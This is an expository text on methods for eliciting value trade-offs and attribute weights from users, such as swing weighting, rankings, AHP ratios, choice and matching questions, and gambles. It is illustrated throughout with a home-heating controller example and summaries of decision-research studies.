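In *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, Baron (1997) holds that people do have values and that their answers measure them with error. On this view, the user has a trade-off rate and at least one of the answers is wrong. The remedy is to ask in several ways and check that the answers fit together. For instance, someone who thinks a medical treatment is worth either $50 or two hours of their time should value an hour at about $25. If the answers don't fit, the system can point this out and let the person reconsider. O'Donoghue and colleagues also recommend collecting both choices and valuations. In their data, choices varied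 about twice as much as valuations, which would be a reason to give the €8 more weight. Baron also distrusts choice questions, because people who choose rely too much on the general importance of a goal. But the £60,000 lives are a reason not to simply believe the matching answer.

Fischhoff (2006) argues in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that people can't know in advance what they want in every situation, so they work out specific preferences from more basic values. The heating user cares about comfort, health and staying out of debt, but may never have turned these into euros per degree. To do that, they need to know whether they would want a jumper at 19°C and what else they could do with €18, so the system should supply such facts before it asks.

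It should also check that the user has understood the offer. Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick, in *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment* (1999), warn that people who misunderstand or mistrust an offer may evaluate a different one. A user whose bedroom is always colder than the thermostat setting may hear "19°C" and picture 17°C. Their answer would then seem to show that they value warmth highly, when in fact they doubt the heating. Baron, whose position is close to theirs, accepts that people often have to construct an answer because they lack information, but denies that this means they have no values to measure.

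Slovic goes further and argues that people often construct the preference itself while they answer, so the user may have had no trade-off rate until the controller asked for one. People might start from a number in the question and adjust it, ignore whatever the options have in common, or choose the option that does better on the more important goal. If so, averaging a hundred answers wouldn't bring the controller closer to a true rate, because there isn't one. There is also no neutral way to word the question, so an energy company that earns more when customers use more heat could pick the wording that produces answers favoring warmer homes, even if every customer answers sincerely.

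A system built on this view would store each answer with the question that produced it, and would not assume that the answer holds for other decisions. It would also have to help the user form a preference. Slovic cites a proposal that people who design surveys about the environment should work like architects, who build something that will stand up, rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there.

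All three views allow for reversals, so reversals alone can't settle this disagreement. A better test would be to take two similar groups through different but equally careful series of questions, with full information and time to reconsider. Arriving at about the same trade-off rate would support Baron or Fischhoff, while settling confidently on different rates would support Slovic.

Whether people know what a goal is worth to them may also depend on the decision. Slovic's claim is mainly about choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as surgery or a change of career. Someone who has paid the heating bills in the same house for ten winters may well know what an extra degree of warmth is worth to them. A tenant in their first week with an unfamiliar heating system probably doesn't, so the controller should rely less on that tenant's first answer.

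## Asking about the goals themselves: ratings, rankings and swing weights

The quickest way to get a weight from the user is to ask how much each goal matters, without mentioning any options. Suppose the user says warmth is 70% of what matters and cost is 30%, so the controller sets w to 0.7. In the table, the temperature runs from 17°C to 21°C and the bill varies by €30, so this weight implies a trade-off rate of €17.50 per degree. If the coldest option were 20°C, the temperature range would be only one degree, and the same weight would imply a rate of €70 per degree.

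The user can't have meant both rates, and probably meant neither, because nobody told them which temperatures and bills to compare. Morton and Fasolo (2009) write in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis* that they consider such questions meaningless and refuse to answer them. Most people answer readily, so the problem is easy to miss.

### Whether people take the range into account

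Mentioning the ranges helps only if people use them. A weight is range-sensitive if it grows and shrinks with the range of its goal, as the value function requires. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested three ways of asking for weights in two experiments. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, describes one of the problems, about a job's salary and holidays. The starting salary ran from $25,000 to $35,000, while the holidays ran from 10 to 20 days or from 5 to 25. The second holiday range is twice as wide, so it should count about twice as much against the same difference in salary.

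Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives Fischer's results on an index where 0 means that people didn't adjust their weights at all and 1 means that they adjusted them fully:

| Method | What participants did | Range sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct importance | Gave each range a weight | 0.12 |
| Swing weights | Judged the size of one improvement as a fraction of the other | 0.62 |
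| Trade-off weights | Changed the top salary until both ranges mattered equally | 0.63 to 0.78 |

The direct weights hardly changed between the two versions. Someone who rates holidays half as important as salary in both is valuing a day off at $500 in one and $250 in the other. These participants could see the ranges, so printing "17–21°C" next to an importance question won't fix it. According to Fischer, the more a task makes people compare the value of one improvement with the value of another, the more they take the range into account.

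Trade-off weights came closest to the ideal but had another bias, giving the most important goal more weight than the other two methods did. Asking about specific amounts doesn't guarantee that people attend to them. In a study Baron cites, people would pay only 20% more for a car safety device that prevented 12 injuries per 100,000 than for one that prevented 4.

Other experiments also found that people adjust their weights too little when the range changes. Von Nitzsch and Weber found this with both methods they tried in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993). When Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked students in 1978 to weight the features of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants, the weights barely changed with the range. The two researchers suggested that people already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change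 their weights when the list of options changes slightly.

That would be sensible, because the heating user's feeling that warmth matters comes from many winters rather than from three settings on a screen. But the controller doesn't know what range the user has in mind, and asking might not help. Von Nitzsch and Weber also tried weights based on an "intuitive range" and found them no better than weights based on other ranges.

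Keeney lists 12 common mistakes in making value trade-offs. In *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives*, Montibeller (2018) says the most frequent mistake in setting weights is to assume that they measure "direct importance". Specialists have known for decades that this is a mistake. In 1994, Edwards and Barron wrote that ignoring the range made SMART, a popular rating method that Edwards had developed, "not intellectually acceptable" (quoted in Parnell and Trainor's *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, 2009). Yet direct rating is still common. *Multicriteria decision analysis in the Italian healthcare context* (2026) found that 9 of 19 studies used it and only one used swing weighting.

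### Ratings, rankings and ratios

Direct rating takes three steps:

1. Ask the user to give the most important goal 100 points.
2. Ask for points for each other goal, so that a goal half as important gets 50.
3. Divide each goal's points by the total to get its weight.

If warmth gets 100 points and saving gets 60, w is 0.625 and the controller picks A. But the points don't refer to any particular number of degrees or euros.

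The result also depends on how the designer divides up the goals. Morton and Fasolo report that people give a goal more total weight when the designer splits it into parts, because they tend to spread points evenly over the list. If the controller lists "a warm living room", "a warm bedroom" and "a low bill", a user who gives each the same number of points puts two-thirds of the weight on warmth, which works out to €15 a degree. If it lists only "warmth" and "a low bill", equal points put half the weight on warmth, which works out to €7.50 a degree and leads to option B.

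A ranking avoids numbers altogether. To turn it into weights, the designer can use the rank-order centroid:

1. Ask the user to put the n goals in order of importance.
2. For the goal in position i, add up the fractions 1/i, 1/(i + 1) and so on to 1/n.
3. Divide the sum by n to get the weight.

With two goals, the first gets a weight of (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75 and the second gets (1/2)/2 = 0.25. With three, the weights are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. These are the averages of all the weights that fit the ranking. In the two-goal case, the ranking limits w to between 0.5 and 1, and the middle of that interval is 0.75.

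In the heating example, a user who ranks warmth first gets a rate of €22.50 a degree and option A, while one who ranks saving first gets €2.50 a degree and option C. Nobody gets B, although B is best for everyone whose rate is between €6 and €9. The centroid is a reasonable guess when the system has no other information, but here it turns a slight preference into a strong one. Edwards and Barron used the centroid in SMARTER, their corrected version of SMART, in which the user ranks the improvements from each goal's worst level to its best instead of ranking the goals. The ranking then takes the ranges into account, but the controller still couldn't choose B.

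The Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method developed by Thomas Saaty, uses ratios. *Stakeholder priorities for sustaining operations and maintenance of school sanitation facilities* (2026), a study of school toilets in Kampala, describes the procedure:

1. For each pair of goals, ask which is more important and by how much, from 1 (equally important) to 9.
2. Enter the answers in a square table with a row and a column for each goal. If warmth against saving is 3, saving against warmth is 1/3.
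3. Compute the table's principal eigenvector, which is the set of weights that best reproduces the ratios, and scale it to add up to 1.
4. Check the answers for consistency. The consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1), where λ is the table's largest eigenvalue and n is the number of goals.

With two goals, if the user says that one is r times as important as the other, its weight is r/(r + 1). If the user says that warmth is twice as important as saving, w is 0.667 and the rate is €15. If the user says three times, the weights are the same as the centroid weights. The only whole-number answer that leads to B is "equally important", so the scale is too coarse for this decision.

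The consistency check needs at least three goals. Suppose the user also wants the heating to be quiet, and says warmth is twice as important as saving and saving is three times as important as quiet. Warmth should then be six times as important as quiet. If the user says six, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the index is zero. If they say three, λ is 3.054 and the index is 0.027. Comparing this index with the one for random answers shows whether the user should reconsider. The check can catch a slip or a contradiction, but it can't detect a missing range, because a user can give consistent ratios while thinking of a different temperature range from the one in the table.

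### Swing weighting

Swing weighting uses almost the same arithmetic as direct rating, but the points refer to specific improvements:

1. Describe an imaginary option with the worst level of every goal, here 17°C for €60.
2. Ask which single goal the user would raise to its best level first.
3. Give that improvement 100 points.
4. Ask how many points each other improvement deserves in comparison.
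5. Divide each improvement's points by the total.

Suppose the user would rather go from 17°C to 21°C than from €60 to €30. Warmth gets 100 points, and the user gives the saving 80. The weight on warmth is 100/180 = 0.556, so A has a value of 0.556, B has 0.544 and C has 0.444. The controller picks A. If the user had given the saving 90 points, the weight on warmth would be 100/190 = 0.526, and the controller would pick B, which would have a value of 0.547 to A's 0.526.

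The choice changes at about 83 points, and few people could say whether they mean 80 or 90. Pöyhönen's *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998) found, in an experiment with five weighting methods, that people favour certain numbers and often use them only to express an order. A user who thinks in tens won't answer 83. The controller should therefore translate the points into euros before relying on them. Eighty points imply €9.38 a degree and 90 imply €8.33, which are close to the €9 threshold between A and B, on either side of it. A wrong choice would also lose the user little. A user with a rate of €8.33 who gets A pays €18 for 2 degrees worth €16.67 to them, a loss of €1.33. The controller can check the answer by asking the user to choose between A and B directly.

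With only two goals, the ranking in step 2 is in effect a choice between options A and C. Raising warmth first gives A (21°C for €60), and raising saving first gives C (17°C for €30). So the prominence effect may influence the ranking, as it does any other choice.

With more goals, the designer can write out each improvement as a complete imaginary option, which makes the ranges hard to overlook. Montibeller did this in a project that ranked types of dry food by risk for two United Nations agencies. The experts saw imaginary foods, each with the highest level on one measure and the lowest on all the others. They ranked these foods, gave the top one 100 points and scored the rest in proportion.

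People can still slip back into rating importance. Parnell and Trainor, who taught swing weighting to engineering students, found that students said they understood it but then gave importance weights for any measure they thought they knew well. Users also think they know warmth well, so the controller can test for this mistake by asking about a smaller improvement, such as from 20°C to 21°C. A user who gave 100 points to 4 degrees and 80 to the saving should give about 25 to one degree, or a different number if they can explain why that degree matters more or less than the others. If they still put warmth ahead of the saving, they are probably ignoring the range.

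### Scales that don't depend on the options

Monat draws a different lesson from the evidence on range sensitivity. He argues that if people don't adjust their weights when the scale changes, analysts should use a global scale with fixed ends instead of a local scale based on the options.

His example is a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each:

| Car | Price | Miles per gallon | Performance | Style |
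|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | $16,100 | 26 | 8 | 7 |
| Saturn | $16,000 | 23 | 5 | 5 |
| Cavalier | $15,900 | 22 | 5 | 4 |

On local scales from 0 to 10, the Cavalier gets all 10 points for price because it is $200 cheaper than the Accord, and it wins 7 to 3 overall. Fully correcting for the narrow price range would cut the weight on price to 0.179, and the Accord would win easily. But Monat calculates that if the buyer adjusted only as much as Fischer's participants did with swing weights, price would keep a weight of 0.507 and the Cavalier would still win.

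To build a global scale instead, the analyst asks the buyer to name an excellent price, which scores 10, and a terrible one, which scores 0. If these are $12,000 and $20,000, the three cars score between 4.875 and 5.125 on price. The $200 difference then has little effect, and the Accord wins without any correction to the weights.

Monat tried both methods on 42 students and staff at his university, using similar cars priced at about $23,000. The Accord came first for all 42 with global scales and importance weights, and for 41 with local scales and swing weights, so the failure in his example was rare in practice. The methods differed lower in the rankings, where swing weighting put the Cavalier ahead of the Saturn for six people. Two-thirds of the participants preferred giving importance weights.

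Monat counts the six as errors because the Saturn beats the Cavalier on fuel economy and style and costs only $100 more. But the Saturn is better by only one mile per gallon and one point of style, and some people would reasonably prefer to keep the $100. He compared the results with his own expectations, not with which car the participants would have chosen. He also designed the experiments around cases where local scales were likely to fail.

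A bigger objection is that people choose different ends for their scales. In the experiment, the "terrible" price ranged from $22,000, which is less than any of the cars cost, to $60,000. One person's ends also depend on how the question is worded. Monat suggests that someone asked about a dozen eggs might give 80¢ and $3.50 as the best and worst prices they know of, but 10¢ and $10 as the best and worst they can imagine. The weights have to change with the ends, so an importance rating on a global scale has the same defect as before.

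Suppose two heating users both say that warmth and cost are equally important, and both use a scale from €20 to €100 for the weekly bill. One uses a temperature scale from 15°C to 23°C, so each degree is worth €10 and option A ranks first. The other has lived in a colder house and uses a scale from 10°C to 25°C, so each degree is worth €5.33 and option C ranks first.

The solution is to ask the swing question about the ends of the global scale: would the user rather go from 15°C to 23°C, or from €100 to €20? Combining the two methods this way allows for the range only once, although Monat doubts that anyone should combine them because this seems to allow for it twice. In the value function, a weight always stands for the whole length of its scale, so the user has to consider that length once, wherever the ends are.

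A weight elicited this way stays valid when the available options change. With such a weight, the controller from the first section would have kept choosing B when a guest's arrival ruled out C, instead of wrongly switching to A.

The drawback is that the user has to compare larger and less familiar changes. The first two degrees above 15°C probably matter more than the last two below 23°C, so a straight-line score is less plausible between 15°C and 23°C than between 17°C and 21°C. Fischer preferred local scales because the real options may look almost identical on a wide one. The ends of a wide scale can also become outdated. In 1973 one of Monat's colleagues thought 40¢ a terrible price for a gallon of petrol, but by 2009 the price had to reach $4 to seem terrible. Some analysts replace the ends with a "good" and a "neutral" level, and believe that importance ratings then agree with swing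 weights. Morton and Fasolo knew of no direct test of this.

### Different weights from the same person

The same person can give different weights under different methods, which suggests that the methods don't all measure the same thing. In *Does technique matter* (2014), Van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues had 60 students weight 14 criteria for funding new medical treatments. Each student used a five-point importance rating and one other method. When the researchers averaged the weights over everyone who used the same pair of methods, the two sets agreed well, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.97. Individual students' two sets of weights agreed less, with average correlations from 0.43 to 0.66.

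Much of the disagreement seems to come from unstable answers or from how the criteria were grouped, not only from the method. Fifteen of the students gave five-point ratings both times, with the criteria grouped under headings in one version, and their two sets of weights had an average correlation of just 0.53. Van Til and colleagues conclude that the choice of method hardly matters for group decisions. But a heating controller serves one household, which has too few people for errors to reliably cancel out.

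They recommend ratio comparisons partly because these separated the most and least important criteria by the widest margin. But a scale that goes up to 9 naturally produces wide margins, and nobody knew the students' true weights, so the widest margin may not be the most accurate.

Importance ratings and swing weights can put the same goals in different orders. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs* describes a study in which 25 healthcare officials in Russia used both methods in interviews a week apart, and the order of their criteria differed between the two methods.

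In *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* (2024), Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues compared swing weights with weights inferred from choices. In their survey, 307 patients with lung cancer ranked and scored improvements, such as raising the chance of surviving five years from 10% to 40%, and also made 12 choices between pairs of treatments. Survival came first on average with both methods, but the individual rankings agreed only moderately (about 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The choices also gave more unequal weights than the swing scores did. The prominence effect might explain this difference, but a missing range can't, because both tasks used the same ranges.

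### Which method to use

The effort depends mostly on the number of goals:

| Method | Answers for 5 goals | Answers for 14 goals |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 5 scores | 14 scores |
| Ranking with centroid weights | 1 ordered list | 1 ordered list |
| Ratio comparisons | 10 ratios | 91 ratios |
| Swing weighting | 1 ordered list and 4 scores | 1 ordered list and 13 scores |

For a few goals and a known set of options, swing weighting is the best choice. Its weights respond far more to the range of outcomes across the options than direct ratings do, and it takes hardly any longer. It also did best of the methods compared in *Appraising patient preference methods for decision-making in the medical product lifecycle* (2020), though that appraisal covered how well methods meet the needs of drug developers and regulators, not whether the weights are accurate. If the options aren't known yet,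 the designer can ask the same question with fixed worst and best levels for each goal, and store those levels with the weight.

Some users will struggle with the scores. Montibeller notes that people find ranking easier than giving numerical weights, and that their rankings are more stable. For these users, the controller can rank the improvements and use centroid weights. This makes more sense with five goals than with two. Morton and Fasolo describe early results in which people less comfortable with numbers preferred verbal labels such as "weak" or "strong" when scoring options. The same may be true of weights, but the designer still has to turn the labels into numbers, and each label has to describe a stated improvement.

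Ratio comparisons are worth the extra answers mainly when there are at least three goals and the designer wants to catch contradictions. The questions should compare improvements, such as "How many times more would you value going from 17°C to 21°C than going from €60 to €30?" Van Til and colleagues had 14 goals, considered 91 comparisons too many, and grouped the goals to reduce the number. A system could instead select the most informative comparisons as it goes along.

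Direct rating is suitable for finding out which goals to include. If a user rates quiet heating 0 out of 100, the controller probably doesn't need to ask about it again. The controller shouldn't use these ratings to set the weights, because the heating user's 70% for warmth could mean either €17.50 or €70 a degree.

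## Asking about outcomes: choices, matching and ranked examples

The controller can ask about particular temperatures and bills instead of asking how much warmth matters. The ranges are then part of the question, and the user doesn't have to name a trade-off rate. Picking A over B shows that a degree is worth more than €9 to the user, and picking C over B shows that it is worth less than €6.

The table shows four ways to ask, with the answers of a user who would pay €8 per degree and never makes a mistake.

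| Format | Question | Answer | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Would you rather have 21°C for €60 or 19°C for €42? | 19°C for €42 | Less than €9 a degree |
| Matching | At what cost would 21°C be exactly as good as 19°C for €42? | €58 | €8 a degree |
| Ranking | Put these in order: 21°C for €60, 19°C for €42, 17°C for €30. | B, A, C | €7.50 to €9 a degree |
| Gamble | You can have 21°C for €60, or a gamble between 21°C for €30 and 17°C for €60. What chance of winning would make them equally good? | 52% | w = 0.52, about €8 a degree |

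### Choices and the logistic model

A choice takes a few seconds but reveals little. This user's answer rules out A and leaves both B and C. The answer could also be a slip, especially if the two options are almost equally good to the user. Burnat (2026), in *QUIVER*, describes a program that searches for good designs and questions the user along the way. It uses a standard formula for such slips, the logistic model:

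probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

The number β describes how reliably the user picks the option with the higher value. When β is zero, the user picks at random, and as β rises, the user picks the higher-value option more often. With β at 20, a user who would pay €9 a degree picks A half the time, one who would pay €12 picks it 82% of the time, and one who would pay €20 picks it 98% of the time. A user who would pay €8 should pick B, but picks A 34% of the time.

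The controller can use these probabilities to learn from an answer without treating it as certain. Suppose rates of €8 and €12 are equally likely at first, and the user picks A. A user with a rate of €12 is more than twice as likely to pick A as one with a rate of €8, so the probability of €12 rises from 50% to 71%. Burnat's program does this with 2,048 candidate sets of weights, multiplying the probability of each set by the probability that a user with those weights would give that answer.

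A choice between almost tied options is noisy but informative, because the probability of picking A changes fastest with w when the options are close. Burnat gives a formula in which the information from a choice falls to zero at a tie, but this seems to be a mistake. The formula squares the difference between the options' values when it should square the difference between their scores.

The logistic model allows for random errors but not for a consistent bias like the prominence effect that Tversky and colleagues found. If warmth is the user's more important goal, a hundred choices will make the controller's estimate of the rate more precise but leave it too high.

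### Matching questions and lists of choices

A matching answer gives the rate directly:

trade-off rate = (matched cost − €42) / 2 degrees

Burnat uses a more general equation that works for any number of goals. The user adjusts one goal of an option until it is as good as another option, which gives

weight of the adjusted goal × change in its score = value of the fixed option − value of the option before the change

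Here the user lowers A's cost by €2, which raises its saving score by 2/30. The equation becomes (1 − w) × 2/30 = (0.6 − 0.1w) − w, so w is 0.516 and the rate is again €8.

People make errors here too, and Burnat assumes these follow a bell curve. An answer that is €4 too high raises the rate by €2, which would change the controller's choice from B to A. The controller could halve this error by asking the user to match 21°C with option C instead, because it would then divide the answer by 4 degrees. But people may be less consistent about large trade-offs. *The effect of bi-criteria conflict on matching-elicited preferences* describes a test in which people match in one direction and then back again. The two answers should agree, but they differ systematically, and the gap grows with the size of the trade-off.

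To try this test on the heating user, the controller can ask what temperature at €42 would be as good as 21°C for €58. An answer of 19°C would be consistent with the user's earlier €58 answer, which implies a rate of €8 a degree. If the user says 19.2°C, then 1.8 degrees are worth €16, or €8.89 a degree. Scale compatibility probably makes the rate from the euro answer too low and the rate from the temperature answer too high. Both rates lead to option B, so the controller needn't decide between them. In *Bi-Matching*, Delquié (1997) proposed a different form of matching question to reduce the bias from scale compatibility.

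The range of possible answers can also influence the number people give. Drichoutis and Horlick told people what an item was worth and asked for the lowest price they would accept for it. The average price rose when the highest possible offer rose, even though the item's value stayed the same. A slider that goes up to €100 might therefore produce higher answers than one that stops at €70.

A list of choices is a compromise between the two formats. The controller could compare 19°C for €42 with 21°C at €48, €52, €56, €60 and €64, and ask at what price the user would switch. Someone who accepts €56 but refuses €60 would pay between €7 and €9 per degree, so B is best. In the experiment in *I Choose For You* (2026), clicking on one row filled in all the others, so nobody could switch more than once.

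The size and order of the amounts in a list can still influence people's answers. Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues (2013) found this in *How to measure time preferences*, where they asked people to compare money now with money later. One of their lists set $300 now against $250, $475, $900 and further amounts in ten years. A designer can show the amounts in ascending order to some users and descending order to others, and check whether the switching points differ.

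### Cheap choices against costlier matching

Matching takes more effort than choosing, though perhaps not much more. Burnat cites a 2025 study by Haidinger, Burnat and others, in which matching took 83 roofing professionals about 15% more time and effort. To test whether the extra information justifies the extra effort, Burnat ran simulations in which a program had a budget of 500 units for finding a good design. Testing a design used 5 units, a choice question used 1 and a matching question used 1.15. The simulated users had fixed random weights and made slightly larger errors when matching.

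The table gives the average regret on two test problems with three goals each. Regret is the value lost by recommending a design that is not the best for the user.

| What the program could ask | Moderate problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.43 | 3.77 |
| Choices only | 2.24 | 3.90 |
| Matching only | 2.24 | 3.90 |
| Either, depending on expected information per unit of cost | 2.14 | 2.82 |

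Choice and matching questions did equally well in the simulations. The program that could use both did best, but this may be because it asked fewer questions, which left more money to test designs. It asked 36 questions and could test about 92 designs. The programs limited to one format asked about 400 choice questions or 347 matching questions and could test only about 20 designs. To find out whether mixing helps, Burnat would have to compare the mixed program with one that asked 36 questions of a single kind. The difference could also be due to chance, because there were only five runs and the results on the hard problem varied so much.

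The simulations don't point to a good mix of question types either. On one easy problem, matching made up 20% of the questions in the main experiment but 62% in the no-fatigue condition of an experiment on fatigue. The simulated users all had preferences that fitted the program's formula, so none showed a prominence effect or had to work out what they wanted.

### Ranking several options

A ranking contains a comparison for every pair of options. This matters more as the number of options grows, since 15 options make 105 pairs (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026, *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*). The controller needs only the top option to set this week's heating, but the order of the other two narrows the rate for future weeks. The rate is between €7.50 and €9 if the user ranks the three B, A, C, and between €6 and €7.50 if the user ranks them B, C, A.

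A ranking can also show that the value function is wrong. Three options have six possible orders, but the function allows only four, because B can never come last. A user who ranks B last may have made a mistake, or may find 19°C hardly more comfortable than 17°C. In the second case, the controller needs a curved warmth score.

*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) compares ranking with pairwise comparison and clustering. In each round, the software picked a new option based on the user's earlier answers. In pairwise comparison, the user judged the new option against the best one so far. In ranking, they inserted it into an ordered list. In clustering, they sorted the options into the best one, good ones and bad ones.

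In one study, 50 people recruited online spent one minute each on pairwise, ranking and clustering questions about jobs that differed in salary, length of probation and days of working from home. Participants answered about 15 pairwise questions, but only 8 to 10 ranking or clustering questions. All three formats led to jobs of similar quality. Ranking was the most popular format and clustering the least, although slightly more people found ranking too much effort. People most often felt that the software understood them when it asked about pairs.

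In simulations by Zintgraf and colleagues, ranking led to better options than the same number of pairwise questions, but this advantage did not appear in the experiment with real people. Participants in that experiment answered on behalf of a fictional person whose preferences they had read about, so it doesn't show which format works best when people answer for themselves.

Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam used their own judgement to choose among 75 traffic-control settings with 11 goals, such as shorter queues in different directions. Both preferred ranking to comparing pairs, and needed fewer questions with it (8 and 12, against 22 and 20). They arrived at the same setting when they ranked, but at different ones when they compared pairs. This might mean ranking is more reliable, but two people could easily agree by coincidence, and nobody knew which setting was best for either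 of them.

Later work found less benefit from plain ranking. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026, written in 2022), Ou, Mayer and colleagues had 360 people guide software that summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photos, with each person using one of six answer formats. People decided fastest when comparing pairs, and plain ranking did not clearly improve the results. Ou and colleagues recommend having people rank options by placing them on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent", which also shows how far apart the options are.

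Ou and colleagues have better evidence for this format with photos than with text. With photos, it had a higher estimated value than pairs or plain ranking. They claim the same for text summaries, but their figures show no significant advantage over plain ranking, and pairs scored higher. The software estimated these values from the users' answers, so a format might score well because its answers are easier to model, even if people don't like the results any better.

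Every format should let users say that two options are equally good. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, let participants select several options from a menu to help distinguish indifference from indecision. For the heating user, a tie between A and B suggests a rate close to €9. "I don't know" needs a separate button because it doesn't suggest any particular rate. Ou and colleagues found that people chose "I don't know" more often when they had to rank options without ties.

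### Gambles for uncertain results

The questions so far apply when the cost of each option is known in advance. If the weather is uncertain, option A might have an even chance of costing €50 or €70. The average is still €60, but some users would accept a fixed bill above €60 to avoid the risk of paying €70. The controller can ask the user what fixed bill would be as good as this gamble.

If the user says €62, the controller can treat A as 21°C for €62. If B's cost is certain, the user should then choose A only if a degree is worth more than €10, instead of €9. To use the answer for other gambles, the controller needs a utility function, which is a value function that also reflects the user's attitude to risk. With €50 scored as 1 and €70 as 0, the even gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so €62 must also score 0.5. A straight line between those points would give €62 a score of only 0.4.

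The controller could instead fix the certain bill at €62 and ask what chance of paying €50 would make the gamble equally good. The answer should be 50%, but Hershey and Schoemaker found in 1985 that people often answer these two kinds of question inconsistently. Delquié (1993), in *Inconsistent Trade-Offs Between Attributes*, studied how the form of the answer contributes to this inconsistency.

A gamble can also measure w, as in the table at the start of this section. Winning gives the best level of both goals, worth 1, and losing gives the worst of both, worth 0, so the gamble's expected value equals the chance of winning. Option A is worth w, so the gamble and Option A are equally good when the chance of winning is w.

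This question is mathematically neat but poor for the heating user. Few people could tell 52% from 55%, yet the first answer should lead to B and the second to A. A user who dislikes risk will also ask for a higher chance of winning, which the controller would wrongly treat as a stronger preference for warmth. If the results are certain, a choice or matching question avoids both problems.

### Building good pairs

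Before asking about trade-offs, the designer should check that the list of goals is complete. Taillandier and Gaffuri (2012), in *Objective Function Designing Led by User Preferences Acquisition*, did this for software that simplifies buildings on maps. They start with pairs of results that score the same on every measure. If the user still prefers one, something that matters to them isn't being measured. The heating controller could offer two schedules that both average 19°C and cost €42, one warmer in the morning and the other in the evening. A user who prefers one of them has a third goal besides average temperature and cost.

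Taillandier and Gaffuri next vary one measure at a time to learn how quality changes with it. If the user prefers 21°C to 23°C at the same price, warmer is no longer better and the controller needs a different warmth score. They then vary two measures together to learn which matters more. Because only two measures differ, the user has one trade-off to consider, and the answer must refer to it.

PAPRIKA, short for Potentially All Pairwise RanKings of all possible Alternatives, builds a whole questionnaire this way. Each goal has a few levels, and the user compares imaginary options that differ on two goals. After each answer, the software works out which other comparisons are now settled and skips them. Suppose the heating user also wants quiet. If they prefer the warmth improvement to the saving, and the saving to the quiet, the software can infer that they prefer the warmth to the quiet.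 The user still has to say whether they prefer the warmth to the saving and the quiet together.

The software then finds points for each level that fit all the answers, using linear programming, a method for finding numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities. Each level has its own points, so the first two degrees can be worth more than the next two. Eight goals with four levels each produce over two billion pairs in which neither option is better on everything, but the user answers only about 95 questions. However, a wrong answer can also settle many comparisons that the user never sees.

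Once the checks are done, the designer should leave out dominated options, meaning those that are not Pareto-optimal. Dewancker, McCourt and Ainsworth (2016), in *Interactive Preference Learning of Utility Functions for Multi-Objective Optimization*, exclude them because the answer is already known. Dominated options can also distort a choice, because people may find an option more attractive when they see it next to a similar but worse one (the attraction effect). Showing the rejected setting of 20°C for €65 next to A, B and C could therefore make A more attractive.

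The levels should also be realistic. Zintgraf and colleagues show only achievable options because unachievable ones could bias users, raise false hopes and waste questions. A matching question can't always follow this rule, since the user's answer creates an option that may not exist. The controller should explain that €58 is a hypothetical price, so the user doesn't treat the question as a negotiation and give a low answer.

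The designer should also vary which goal comes first. Carlson, Meloy and Russo reported in 2006 that the order of a product's features can affect which product people choose. If half the questions begin with the temperature and half with the cost, any advantage of coming first should roughly cancel out. Showing people the full range of temperatures and bills before the first question may also help. *Improving Preference Assessment* examines this approach.

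### When choices and matching disagree

One reason to ask for choices is that people make them every day. Hardisty and colleagues found that choices were easier to understand than matching and better at predicting real behaviour, such as smoking and paying off credit card debt. A controller that needs to predict which setting the user would pick should probably ask for choices.

Matching is useful because each answer contains more information and the prominence effect is weaker. Hardisty and colleagues also found that it gave participants fewer hints about the answer the researchers expected.

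Answers in money may also depend less on how the options are presented. In 22 studies, Lee, Mazar and Morewedge (2026, *Why Context Influences Preferences…*) found that timing, wording and added options affected prices less than choices, because people who set a price also think about what similar things cost elsewhere. The difference appeared only when the options had features closely linked to market prices, such as the size of a flat. This supports matching only in part, since participants priced options instead of adjusting one to equal another. Thinking of market prices could also make answers more stable without making them more accurate. For example, a heating user who recalls what a neighbour pays may give that figure every time, even if warmth is worth more or less than that to them.

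Huber, Ariely and Fischer got around not knowing people's true values by teaching participants someone else's. Participants then expressed those values through ratings, choices among three options, and matching. Each method had different strengths. The experiment is a good test of how accurately people can express values they know, but it can't show which method would help the heating user work out what a degree is worth.

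If the user's answers disagree, the controller should first check how likely random error is to produce that disagreement. With β at 20, a user who matches at €8 a degree will choose A about a third of the time through random error alone, so one such choice is weak evidence of a real conflict. A user who matches at €3 a degree would choose A only about 0.3% of the time. If they do, they may have misunderstood a question, or they may give warmth much more weight when choosing than when matching.

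If the two answers differ slightly, the controller can combine them by multiplying the probabilities, as Burnat's program does. If they differ a lot, it shouldn't combine them, because the user may have misunderstood one of the questions, and a compromise may not match anything they want. The controller can instead show the user both answers: "You said that 2 extra degrees were worth €6 to you, but you chose to pay €18 for them. Which is closer to what you want?" If the user still wants A, the controller can select it for this week but shouldn't yet store a rate for future weeks.

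## Choosing the next question from the answers so far

The controller can ask three choice questions about the options in the heating table: "A or B?", "B or C?" and "A or C?" If the user will answer only one, the controller should ask the one that helps most. A system with 1,000 options has almost half a million possible pairs, and the best next question depends on the user's earlier answers. To compare the questions, the system needs a record of what is still uncertain about the weights.

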